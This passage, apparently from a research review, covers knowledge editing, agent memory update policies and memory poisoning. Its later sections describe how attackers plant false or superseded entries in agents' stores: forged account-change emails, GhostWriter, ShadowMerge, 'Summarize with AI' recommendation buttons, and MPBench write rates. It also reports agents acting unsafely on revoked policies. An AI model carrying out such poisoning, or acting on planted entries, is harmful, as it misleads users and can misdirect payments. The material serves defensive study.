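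Results for newer editors are mixed. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports that its method outperformed the others it tested after 2,000 edits, and again after 10,000 on Llama-3-8B. But in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), an editor called RoSE scored 67.3% on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but they show that no fixed number of edits is safe or unsafe for all of them.

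Standard tests can also miss serious damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored at chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the usual scores for editing success and for unrelated facts showed no sign of the damage.

Edits can also make a model worse at judging which passages to believe. This subtler loss matters more for agents with a memory store, which need that judgment whenever they read an entry that disagrees with their training. Anand gave models a passage that contradicted what they remembered and measured the odds of the remembered answer against the passage's answer. In one case, 1,000 edits left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU score unchanged to four decimal places but shrank the spread of those odds across unedited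 facts by 36%, which means that the model distinguished less between passages it should believe and passages it should doubt.

### New and conflicting facts compared

None of these experiments shows whether contradiction itself causes the damage, because nearly all the edits were contradictory. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared the two kinds of write directly, mostly in GPT-2-small and also in GPT-2-xl and GPT-J:

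1. The model learns 2,000 facts.
2. It learns 1,000 new facts that conflict with nothing it learned in step 1.
3. In the conflict experiment, it then learns 1,000 facts that contradict those from step 2.

The researchers measured how many of the original 2,000 facts the model still got right. None of the later facts contradicted them, so any loss was damage to unrelated knowledge.

They also varied which neurons, the model's small computing units, could change. "Plastic" neurons had changed least in earlier training, and "stubborn" neurons had changed most. "Candidate" neurons were those the new facts would change most, and "specific" neurons were the strongest candidates outside the stubborn group. They chose a fifth group at random.

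Adding new facts did little harm to the old ones. GPT-2-small retained about 93% of the old facts after plain fine-tuning and more than 98% when only plastic neurons could change. Plastic neurons learned more slowly, though, and the model needed more of them to learn the new facts.

Conflicting facts did far more damage. The table gives results for GPT-2-small after 10, 100 and 1,000 of them. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of old, unrelated facts the model kept, and the second is the percentage of conflicting facts it learned.

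| Method | 10 facts | 100 facts | 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10.7 / 100.0 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
| 8,000 candidate neurons | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |
| 8,000 plastic neurons | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |
| 20,000 random neurons | 68.8 / 94.4 | 47.4 / 87.4 | 23.5 / 99.5 |
| ROME | 89.1 / 24.0 | 43.1 / 30.0 | 15.2 / 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 / 0.0 | 97.6 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 19.8 |

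Of the methods in the table, MEMIT kept the most old knowledge, but it learned almost none of the conflicting facts when there were 10 or 100 of them, and only about a fifth when there were 1,000. Among all the strategies that learned at least three quarters of the conflicting facts, the best kept 73.5% of the old facts after 10 edits, 57.3% after 100 and 24.0% after 1,000. The paper's summary, that accuracy dropped below 60% with only 10 to 100 edits, therefore slightly overstates the loss at 10 edits.

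The model also lost old knowledge when edits failed. With 8,000 plastic neurons, it learned 5.9% of 100 conflicting facts and still lost more than half of its old knowledge. GPT-2-xl likewise lost old facts when it failed to learn the conflicting ones, and GPT-J followed the same general pattern.

### Other explanations for the damage

The difference between 93% and 18% is too large to be noise, but contradiction may not be the only cause. With full fine-tuning, the models needed about twice as many passes through the data to learn conflicting facts as new ones, and more training can do more damage by itself. Clemente and colleagues partly address this problem with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They used the same settings for both kinds of fact, and the conflicting facts still did the damage, although the models learned them poorly.

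However, the same training settings can change the weights by different amounts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that a model forgets more when an update changes its weights more. In its experiments, 24 training steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. That might explain the oddest result in the table, where full fine-tuning on 10 conflicting facts did more damage than on 100 or 1,000. Training on only 10 facts until the model learns them means repeating the same few facts many times. If contradiction alone were responsible, more conflicting facts should do more damage.

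The training order also differed, with the new facts in the second stage and the conflicting facts in the third. The second stage lowered the score by only a few points, so an extra stage is unlikely to account for most of the later loss. A third stage with another 1,000 new facts would have shown whether it did.

Training a model on new facts sometimes harms its recall of old ones. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) trained models on invented biographies and then on new facts alone. Recall of the old facts collapsed and later came back, although the model never saw them again. The old knowledge must have survived while the model couldn't use it. Changing only the position of the new answers turned this temporary loss into steady forgetting. A single test after training, like the one used for the table, can't show whether a fact is gone or temporarily inaccessible.

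*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared three explanations of forgetting: that training teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, that new facts use up limited capacity, and that similar entities interfere with each other. Its synthetic experiments pointed to interference. A contradictory fact has the same subject and property as the old one, so the two overlap about as closely as possible, and contradiction may be an extreme case of this interference.

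The models are also small and old by current standards, and the facts are single short sentences from CounterFact, the collection of false statements that the ROME researchers compiled. The safest conclusion is that contradictory facts did much more damage than new ones in these models, under these training methods. Whether the same holds for a current large model is an open question.

### Detecting a conflict before training

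Clemente and colleagues also tested whether a program could recognize a conflicting fact before the model learned it. For each sentence, they computed the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that training on the sentence would make to the model's weights, but they did not update the weights. A simple classifier then used summary figures for each layer's gradients, such as the mean and the quartiles, to label the sentence novel, familiar or conflicting. The classifier was right 94.7% of the time on a pre-trained GPT-2-small and 99.5% on one fine-tuned on the familiar facts. Using only the model's output probabilities worked about as well, with accuracies of 98.3% and 97.8% respectively.

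The test was probably easier than real use. A language model made up the novel facts, and many contained fantasy names, such as a "Floating Academia of Zephyria" among the "Cloud Realms". A classifier could pick these out without any information about what the model had learned. Telling familiar facts from conflicting ones is more relevant, but the data for this consisted of clear true and false versions of simple facts. It included no half-known facts, changes of state or exceptions to rules.

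### What a correct edit would be

All these scores rely on the assumption that someone knows what the model should believe after an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* raises twelve objections to how researchers define and test editing, several of which concern this assumption.

An edit may not determine what else must change. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both may be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is no obvious answer to where they live instead. A benchmark that accepts only one answer in such cases tests whether the model agrees with the benchmark's designers. In the theory of belief revision, logic alone cannot determine which belief to give up, and editing the weights directly does not remove that difficulty.

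The right conclusion also depends on what else the model believes. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the probability we give to its being venomous, but the size of the change depends on background knowledge, and experts may reasonably disagree about it. A surprising answer after an edit could come from a bad edit or from a sensible inference based on unusual beliefs, and tests of editing rarely check which it was.

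Most edits also don't specify who made the claim or on what evidence. A typical request consists of a prompt, "The Space Needle is in", and an answer, "London", so an editing method can't distinguish a developer's correction from a stranger's falsehood. Researchers sometimes want a model to accept any edit and sometimes want it to resist false ones, and the same test can't count both as success.

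Benchmarks also usually change true answers to false ones, because true facts are easy to collect. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that inserting a falsehood was easier than correcting a mistake, so high scores on these benchmarks may overstate how well a method would correct a model's actual errors.

Finally, a model may not have one set of beliefs to edit. It learned from text by many people who disagree, and it may imitate different speakers in different contexts. Its confidence is also hard to locate. A model can give the answer "Leeds" a probability of 80%, or it can give the sentence "I'm 80% sure it's Leeds" a probability near 100%. An edit that changes one of these may not change the other.

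### From weights to a text store

Replacing the line about account 4471 in a text file leaves every other line exactly as it was, whether or not the new value contradicts the old one. The ten-thousandth replacement is as clean as the first. The damage to unrelated facts and the decline over long sequences both come from facts sharing the same weights, so the percentages in the table above are no guide to how an agent's store will fare. (Text stores do degrade when a model rewrites many entries together, but for different reasons.)

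The failure to work out a new fact's consequences does carry over to memory kept as text. On the reasoning model, SCR, which stores new facts this way, answered only 45% of the questions about consequences correctly, compared with 8% for AlphaEdit. A payments assistant with SCR's accuracy would still need another way to find the entries affected by a supplier's move.

The objections about what a correct edit is also apply to text, except that a text store can record a claim's source and certainty next to the claim. An edit to a weight matrix has no obvious place for either.

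A text entry also doesn't change what the model learned in training. This hardly matters for the supplier's account number, which the model never learned. It matters for public facts, such as who runs a company, because the old name in the weights conflicts with the new one in the store. Ren and colleagues found a similar conflict in edited reasoning models, which could produce the new answer as the next word but often went back to the outdated fact while reasoning. Editing the weights to match the store may not be a good remedy, because Anand found that edited models were worse at judging which passages to believe.

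The conflict classifier doesn't transfer directly either. It detects conflicts with what the model learned in training, but 4471 is only in the store, so 9038 is new to the model without contradicting anything it learned in training.

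## Overwriting, accumulating and superseding old entries

Overwriting one line of a text store deletes that line and leaves the others intact. Suppose the payments assistant has an entry giving a supplier's account as ending in 4471, then accepts an email giving it as ending in 9038. The assistant can overwrite the old entry, or keep both entries and let a model choose between them when it reads them. It can also supersede the old entry, which means keeping it on record but marking it as replaced, with a date and a link to the new one.

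The table follows one supplier through three events. A contract dated 12 January gives the account number as 4471. An email dated 3 March gives it as 9038, and the assistant accepts the new number. On 10 March the supplier explains by phone that the email was a forgery, but doesn't repeat the right number.

| | Overwrite | Keep both | Supersede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store after 12 January | 4471 | 4471 (12 January) | 4471, current |
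| Store after 3 March | 9038 | 4471 (12 January); 9038 (3 March) | 9038, current, replaces 4471; 4471, ended 3 March |
| Query on 5 March: which account do we pay? | 9038 | Both numbers, and the model chooses | 9038 |
| Query on 5 March: which account did we pay in February? | 9038, which is wrong | Both numbers, with dates that point to 4471 | 4471 |
| Store after 10 March | Empty | Both numbers, and a note about the forgery | 4471, current again; 9038, marked as wrong |
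| Query on 11 March: which account do we pay? | No account on record | 4471, if the search finds all three entries and the model connects them | 4471 |

No policy in the table reliably stops the assistant from paying the thief between 3 and 10 March, because that depends on judging whether to believe the email. The policies differ in what the assistant can recover afterwards. It can return to 4471, as the Darwiche–Pearl postulate DP2 requires, only if the store still holds that entry.

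### Mem0's change of policy

Mem0, a memory system sold by a company of the same name, has moved from overwriting old entries to keeping them alongside new ones. In the 2025 design, a model could add, update or delete entries. Chhikara and colleagues also describe an optional version that stored facts as a graph. This version already kept outdated relations, marking them as invalid, so that the system could still reason about the past. In April 2026 the company replaced the main design with one that only adds entries.

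Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) gives the company's reasons for dropping the second model call, which compared new facts with stored ones. The call was slow, and Mem0 says that dropping it cut extraction time roughly in half. The comparison step also lost information, because overwriting sometimes erased key details of the original fact and deletion sometimes removed something that mattered later. In the company's example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and a system that keeps only the new city can't resolve a reference to "your old neighborhood".

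The company also reports that Mem0's overall score on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, rose from 67.8 to 94.4, and that its score for facts that had changed rose from 79.5 to 93.6. But the same release improved the search and began storing what the agent itself had told the user, which the old system often ignored. The largest gain, from 46.4 to 98.2, was on questions about those statements. The figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from no longer overwriting entries.

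Keeping both facts also means having to choose between them later. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of 1 million and 10 million tokens, the new system scored 35.7 and 32.5 on resolving contradictions. The score at 1 million tokens was its lowest in any of the ten categories at that length. It scored much higher on knowledge updates, at 65.0 and 75.0. Mem0 published no BEAM scores for the old design, so it isn't clear whether the new system handles contradictions better or worse than the old one.

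The store also keeps growing. Mem0's migration guide advises customers who can store only a limited number of memories to use expiry dates or clean up periodically.

Other systems still overwrite old entries. In *Uni-Mem* (October 2026), a trained model manages the store, and its update tool replaces an entry's text in place. Under the tool's instructions, the model should use it only for explicit corrections and replacements of the same fact, and should store every new fact in a separate entry. These rules separate contradiction from extension, but a mistaken update still destroys the old text.

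### Validity intervals in Zep and Graphiti

Zep is a commercial memory service built on an open-source engine called Graphiti, which supersedes old facts by dating them. Graphiti stores each fact as an edge, a labeled link between two things, such as a person and a company. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains that the system tracks both when a fact was true in the world and when the system recorded it.

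Graphiti's *Temporal model* gives an example. On 1 March 2025 the system learns that Alice is the chief executive of Acme Corp, as of 1 January 2023. Two weeks later it learns that Bob took over on 1 January 2024. It then holds these two edges:

| Field | Meaning | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid_at | True from | 1 January 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| invalid_at | True until | 1 January 2024 | – |
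| created_at | Recorded on | 1 March 2025 | 15 March 2025 |
| expired_at | Known to be outdated since | 15 March 2025 | – |

Bob was running Acme in February 2024, but anyone who consulted the system on 10 March 2025 would have got Alice's name. The last two fields make it possible to find this out later. An auditor who asks why the payments assistant paid a certain account needs to know what was in the assistant's memory at the time, even if it was false.

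A language model extracts the dates. According to Zep, it uses the time of the message to convert phrases such as "2 years ago" into dates. Zep's *Graph overview* says each edge also links to the messages it came from. According to a talk summarized by AI Engineer, when a fact becomes invalid, the graph also records which messages were responsible. The talk warns that these links can be lost when the system merges two entries for the same company, so the merged entry has to keep the source links of both.

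According to Zep's documentation, the dates do not establish that a fact is true. From the forged email, the system could store a precise start date for an account that was never the supplier's. End dates suit facts that have changed, but if 4471 had been a typing error, an end date of 3 March would wrongly imply that it was correct until then.

### Memory of Memory

Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, present a system called P-Mem that records why a value lost its place as well as when. For each new fact, a language model picks one of six operations. Applied to the supplier, they work like this:

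- ACCEPT makes 9038 current and marks 4471 as superseded. This fits a supplier that has changed banks.
- REJECT makes 9038 current and marks 4471 as wrong. This fits a typing error.
- CONTEST keeps 4471 as the provisional value, flags it as disputed and stores 9038 as an alternative.
- RESOLVE settles a dispute by making one value current and marking the others as wrong.
- REVOKE withdraws the current value and restores the one it replaced.
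- NOOP changes no value, but can record that a further source supports the current one.

The operations distinguish between a change of state, a correction and an unsettled disagreement, which an overwritten field can't do. P-Mem deletes nothing and links each value to the one it replaced, so undoing a mistake means following the link back. Kumiho's movable tags serve a similar purpose.

Qin and Lu tested this with 140 cases about household objects. In each, the store received an object's location, then a false update, then a retraction that named the false location without repeating the true one. P-Mem restored the true location every time, but never did so with retention switched off. A model that read a plain list of all the statements recovered the location in 97.9% of cases when the retraction came immediately, and in 92.0% when it came after 32 unrelated events. Graphiti still had the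 true location in its graph in every case but never restored it, because it has no operation that makes an invalid edge valid again. A system therefore needs a way to reinstate the old value as well as keep it.

A second experiment moved each object several times. After eight moves, P-Mem still gave the right location in all 140 cases, while a model reading the most similar statements was right in 25.0%. That model nearly always read the statements it needed, but they were in order of similarity, and it couldn't tell which came last. Numbering them in order of arrival raised its score to 64.3%. After a single move, the plain statements did as well as P-Mem, or slightly better when the update described the move indirectly (96.4% against 92.9%).

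Qin and Lu also used a benchmark of invented facts in which later facts override earlier ones. With a stream of 455 facts, accuracy on simple questions was 71% for a flat list, 94% for the same list with order numbers, and 95% for P-Mem. On questions that combine several facts, P-Mem reached 41% and the numbered list 14%, because a model reading the list has to pick out the current version of a fact at every step. For a store used mostly for direct questions, dated entries may be nearly as good as full supersession.

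P-Mem did worse on ordinary conversation. On 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, it answered 52.6% correctly from its stored values, while a model that read the most relevant messages answered 69.2% correctly. P-Mem also gave outdated answers more often. The small model that extracted its facts missed changes that people mentioned in passing. A larger model raised the score to 61.5% but filed the same attribute under different names. It spread 20,141 facts across 18,050 slots, and a new value stored in a different slot from the old one did not replace it.

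Another version retrieved the original messages and dropped the older of any two that gave different values for the same attribute. This cut the share of outdated answers from 24.1% to 9.3%, but also lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. On the full set of 500 questions, the same step lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 45.6%. Accuracy fell most, from 29.3% to 15.2%, on questions that require adding things up, such as how many films a user has watched. Each new film is an extension, but the system treated it as contradicting the previous one and dropped the older message.

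The same 4-billion-parameter model did most of the processing in these tests. The latest value was correct unless something retracted it. Qin and Lu acknowledge that P-Mem does not account for a source's authority, so it could well have accepted the thief's email.

### What constant rewriting does to correct lessons

Overwriting a field loses one old value. Consolidation, which rewrites many records or entries into fewer, more general ones, can lose much more. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested consolidation on entirely correct material in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They used puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one colored grid into another.

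GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle in one set of 19 without memory. Researchers then gave it the correct solutions one puzzle at a time and had it update a file of general lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the results that is roughly the success rate.) When each update covered all the solutions together, it kept solving all 19, even after 50 rounds.

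The smaller test used only 19 puzzles, and choosing them because the model had already solved them favored the condition without memory. A larger test, on 33 puzzles, is more informative. Over ten complete runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall from the first round to the tenth. Repeated rewriting did lower performance, but the total loss was about 20 points, compared with 47 in the smaller test.

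As a control, the group let an agent keep or delete raw records, each a puzzle with its solution, without writing any lessons. It did at least as well as an agent that could also write lessons. An agent that had to turn every record into lessons generally did worse. In a further experiment, the group restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

| What each update could do | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
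| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step. Banning it while still allowing deletion gained 20.8 points. But hiding the earlier lessons from a model that could only add new ones gained 20.0, so reading its own flawed lessons did almost as much harm as rewriting them. The agent that could add and delete beat the one that could only add by 14 points, so these results are a reason to avoid rewriting entries but not to keep all of them.

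On the project's web page, Zhang shows how a lesson lost detail as it was rewritten. The task was to recolor the largest object in a grid, and the first version of the lesson gave "max size" as the property to look for. After 50 rewrites, the lesson still read well but no longer specified size. It was to find the maximum of some numeric attribute and change every object that had it.

All the solutions were correct, so they could not contradict each other, and the model could have made each write an extension. Instead, it damaged lessons it had no need to change. An assistant runs the same risk if it rewrites its whole supplier file whenever one supplier changes banks.

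More capable models delay the decline but do not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps with four recent models, and all four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 28%, peaked at 40% and fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and fell to 48%, which was still a gain overall. Raw records are not a complete answer either, because they grow without limit, and the group expects that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction.

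### Changed facts in a short set of notes

Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, measured how well a model keeps track of changed facts when it has to rewrite its own notes. The model read a conversation one session at a time and updated its notes after each, without being able to reread earlier sessions. It then answered a final question from the notes alone. On 78 LongMemEval questions, GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time with the whole conversation and 77% with its notes. It answered 13 questions correctly only with the full conversation and 1 only with the notes, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

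The notes could hold only 300 characters, about three sentences. Patel tested whether this limit was the cause, using a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, and 25 of the questions. Lengthening the conversations from about 2 sessions to about 48 lowered accuracy from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28%. With the larger notes, four answers went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

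With 25 questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from longer notes, and Patel didn't run it on GPT-5.4. The added sessions were also unrelated conversation, not further changes to the same fact, so the test shows how well the notes hold up over a long conversation more than how well they hold up under repeated contradictions.

The errors Patel describes fit this reading. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. It had dropped her from the notes altogether rather than keeping an outdated address, as an assistant might drop a supplier that nobody had mentioned for a month.

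Training can improve the rewriting a little. Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on invented conversations in which a fact changes, and rewarded it for giving the current value. After training, it answered 13 of the 78 real questions correctly, up from 7. This result comes from a single training run.

### Withdrawn entries that still govern behavior

A store that keeps old entries must prevent them from misleading the agent. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems do this: Graphiti, Mem0, LangMem, Cognee and Zep's community edition. In most of their nine scenarios, a newer company policy forbade something risky that an older one had allowed, such as staff sending personal data to outside vendors. In each trial, an agent queried the store with an ordinary question, received up to ten entries and chose between a safe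 and an unsafe action. Nine models went through each scenario ten times, for a total of 810 trials per system.

The researchers first wrote both policies directly into every store except Zep's, which has no way to add a fact that is already revoked. They marked the old policy as revoked wherever the system allowed it. Graphiti returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement, and the agent took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials. Mem0 hides expired entries by default. When the researchers turned that setting off, it behaved much like Graphiti, and the agent took the unsafe action in 42.1% of trials. Across the two systems, the agent took 699 unsafe actions in 1,620 trials, but it took none when a filter removed revoked entries before they reached it.

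The agents received only the text of each entry, without its date or status. Shen and colleagues describe this as the standard way to build such applications. An instruction to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy had been superseded. Including the dates might have helped, as the order numbers did in Qin and Lu's tests. The rates ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with no link to the models' capability.

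Prompts that explicitly forbade the unsafe action seemed to help more. In the five scenarios with such a rule, agents took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials, mostly in one scenario about deleting backups. In the four scenarios without a rule, they took it in 81.0%. But the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways, including how obviously harmful the action was.

A filter can only remove entries that are marked as superseded. When the researchers gave the systems plain text and left them to detect that one policy had replaced another, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee recorded the replacement in none of the nine scenarios, Graphiti in four and Zep in six. The community edition of Zep also didn't pass this mark to the application. Agents took the unsafe action in 81 of 810 trials with Graphiti, far fewer than when the researchers had written the entries themselves, but in 364 of 810 with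 Zep.

Shen and colleagues then built a guard that checks entries before they reach the agent. It withholds those marked as revoked, then withholds the older entry in any conflicting pair. An early version used the order of the search results to judge age. With a store that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and passed on the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both entries when it can't date them, and reports the conflict.

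### Inherited constraints that agents do not recheck

A store can also link every entry to its source and still mislead, if the agent doesn't follow the links. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories from an earlier period, each with a link to the record behind it. The events ran like this:

1. On day 31, a record reports that a targeted discount cost the company customers and forbids using it again. A memory summarizes this.
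2. On day 68, in half of the episodes, a new record withdraws the ban. The memory stays as it was.
3. On day 76, the agent may look up the sources of two of the six memories. For any it picks, it also receives newer records that replace the source.
4. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices, and the agent has to choose a response. The discount is the tempting one.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI looked up the source of a ban in their memory in 20.1% of episodes. When the memory contained no ban, they checked the same source 66.9% of the time. They still obeyed the ban in 116 of the 150 episodes where it was out of date (77.3%). That rate was 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a vendor. The agents seem to have treated the firmly worded prohibition as settled and used their two checks elsewhere.

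The models readily followed the correction once they saw it. In the first run, they followed the new record in all 32 episodes in which they looked it up, but acted in line with it in only 2 of the other 118. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two choices with the source of the ban, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across ten further models, matching decisions rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

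This intervention requires knowing in advance which memory is out of date, so a working agent couldn't use it. Nakayashiki therefore tried methods that don't require this knowledge. Showing the date of the latest source record next to each memory made no clear difference. One sentence telling the agent to prefer memories that state a limit on one of its options raised correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. But in that store, the outdated ban was also the memory that limited the tempting option. If the outdated entry had been about something else, the same advice could have sent the agent to the wrong source.

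The agents also looked up the ban more often when they had a larger budget, in 5.3% of episodes with one check, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. Most real stores hold far more than six entries, so an agent can check only a small fraction of them. Nakayashiki chose the episodes in which the ban was out of date, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice.

In this experiment, the newer record correctly replaced the older one. The error came from the summary, which nobody updated when its source changed. Superseding a record therefore has to include updating the entries derived from it, as Doyle's truth maintenance system did using recorded justifications.

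### When the old entry has to go

Sometimes an agent is not allowed to keep the history at all. If the supplier is a sole trader, the account number is personal data, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person rights over it. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection regulator CNIL, lists the rights to have data corrected (Article 16) and erased (Article 17). According to the Cloud Security Alliance's summary, the grounds for erasure include that the data is no longer necessary for its original purpose, that the person has withdrawn consent, or that someone processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include records that a company has a legal duty to keep.

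Marking 4471 as superseded does not satisfy a request for erasure. Qin and Lu concede this about their own system and note that a privacy deletion has to remove the entry, its embedding and any values derived from it. Hiding an item from search, as Kumiho does when it contracts its belief base, isn't enough either. The number may also appear in the original contract and emails, and in summaries the assistant wrote from them. In a store that only adds entries, several independent entries may contain the same fact, and all of them have to be deleted.

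Provenance links make this search easier because they show which entries came from which record. *From Rights to Runtime* proposes "cascade erasure", with receipts, as part of the memory controls for agents. Truth maintenance would keep a conclusion that has another justification, but erasure has to remove any summary that quotes the account number, however well supported the summary is. Erasure can leave a conclusion that contains nothing about the person. The receipt must not contain the number either. If the assistant later revokes the supplier's current account, the rollback must not restore the erased one.

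Many organizations are not ready for this even with ordinary databases. Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, a law firm's summary of a 2025 European enforcement exercise, singles out two persistent weaknesses: organizations do not classify their data systematically, and their systems lack automated deletion labels. An agent could attach such a label when it writes an entry, recording whose data it is and when it should expire. To add labels later, a model would have to read months of free text and guess which sentences concern the person who asked.

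## Memory poisoning by addition and by replacement

Memory poisoning is an attack that puts false or harmful content into an agent's store to steer later sessions. The forged email that gives a supplier's account as ending in 9038 is one example. It contradicts a stored entry, so a system that compares the two can at least detect the conflict. Other attacks add a falsehood on a subject the store doesn't cover, which leaves no conflict to detect.

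### How a stored falsehood does harm

Agents without a memory already face a related attack called prompt injection, in which a web page, email or document contains a stranger's instruction and the model follows it as if it came from the user. The damage usually ends with the session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely presents forwarding invoices to an outside address as the user's own preference. An agent that stores this preference might leak every invoice it sends from then on, long after the email has left its context window, whereas an agent without memory might leak one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the context, but memory poisoning needs just one successful write.

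Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the attack into three stages. The agent has to write the false content to its store, a later search has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it. The chance of harm is the product of the three:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved)

If an agent stores 90% of an attacker's claims, retrieves half of those when they matter and acts on 40% of the claims it retrieves, the attack succeeds 18% of the time. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn against treating the success rate of the last stage as the rate for the whole attack, and against directly comparing success rates from studies with different protocols.

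Most of the studies below assume an attacker who controls only content that the agent reads while working, such as emails, web pages, documents and tool outputs. In Dash and colleagues' version, the attacker can't read or edit the memory, change the agent's instructions, write messages in the user's name or find out which model the agent runs on. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) also distinguishes insiders, such as contractors who know the company's staff and projects, from outsiders who have only public information.

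*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who can write entries directly into the memory store. It studies forged records that make an agent treat a safety step as already done. The false note that the finance director has phoned the supplier would be such a record.

### False extensions and false replacements

That note is also a false extension, a falsehood that is consistent with everything in the store. Even a perfect contradiction check would pass it.

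A false replacement presents a true entry as out of date. Torres and colleagues illustrate their attack, GhostWriter, with an email saying that a coworker's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that coworker, it sends the message to the attacker. A contradiction check can flag the conflict because the old address is in the store, but it can't tell the email from a genuine notice.

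The same fraud can either contradict the assistant's memory or add to it. An email saying that the supplier has moved to account 9038 contradicts the entry about account 4471. An attacker who knows nothing about belief revision could instead write that the supplier has opened a second account, which contradicts nothing in memory unless the assistant also believes that the supplier has only one.

Some memory systems also keep a false replacement alongside the true fact, so the contradiction persists. Lin and colleagues describe ShadowMerge, an attack on memories that store facts as a graph. The attacker uses ordinary interactions to introduce relations that conflict with the true ones. The system's own merging step then stores the true and false relations next to each other, which makes a later search more likely to return both.

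### Planted recommendations

Businesses already try to plant false extensions. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to add themselves to AI assistants' memories. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. They placed "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking a button opened the reader's assistant with a prewritten request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

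If an assistant has stored no opinion about which companies to trust, this request contradicts nothing in its memory. The request also reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so it falls outside the threat model of Dash's group. A rule that trusts whatever the user says would accept it.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many memories changed or whether anyone lost money. The effect differed between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported. Still, real companies made these attempts with freely available tools, which suggests that trying takes little money or effort. Microsoft also warns that many of the sites have comment sections, and an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what strangers write there.

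### From storage to action

Dash's group built a benchmark, MPBench, that separately measures whether content is written to memory and whether it is used later. It has 3,240 cases in which an agent encounters false or harmful content during an ordinary task, such as reading email or browsing. After the session, a language model checks whether the content is in the memory store. The agent then gets a related request in a new session, to test whether the content affects what it does.

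The content can get into the store in four ways. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something. It may follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful. It may summarize a long session to free up space and keep the false claim in the summary. Or it may turn a task it just completed into a reusable procedure that includes a harmful step.

The group tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "stored" is the share of cases in which the content got into memory. "Stored and used" is the share of all cases in which it also affected the later session. This second figure is the product of two rates the group reports separately.

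| Class of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to remember | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Conditional request | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Claim aimed at session summaries | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Plain false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
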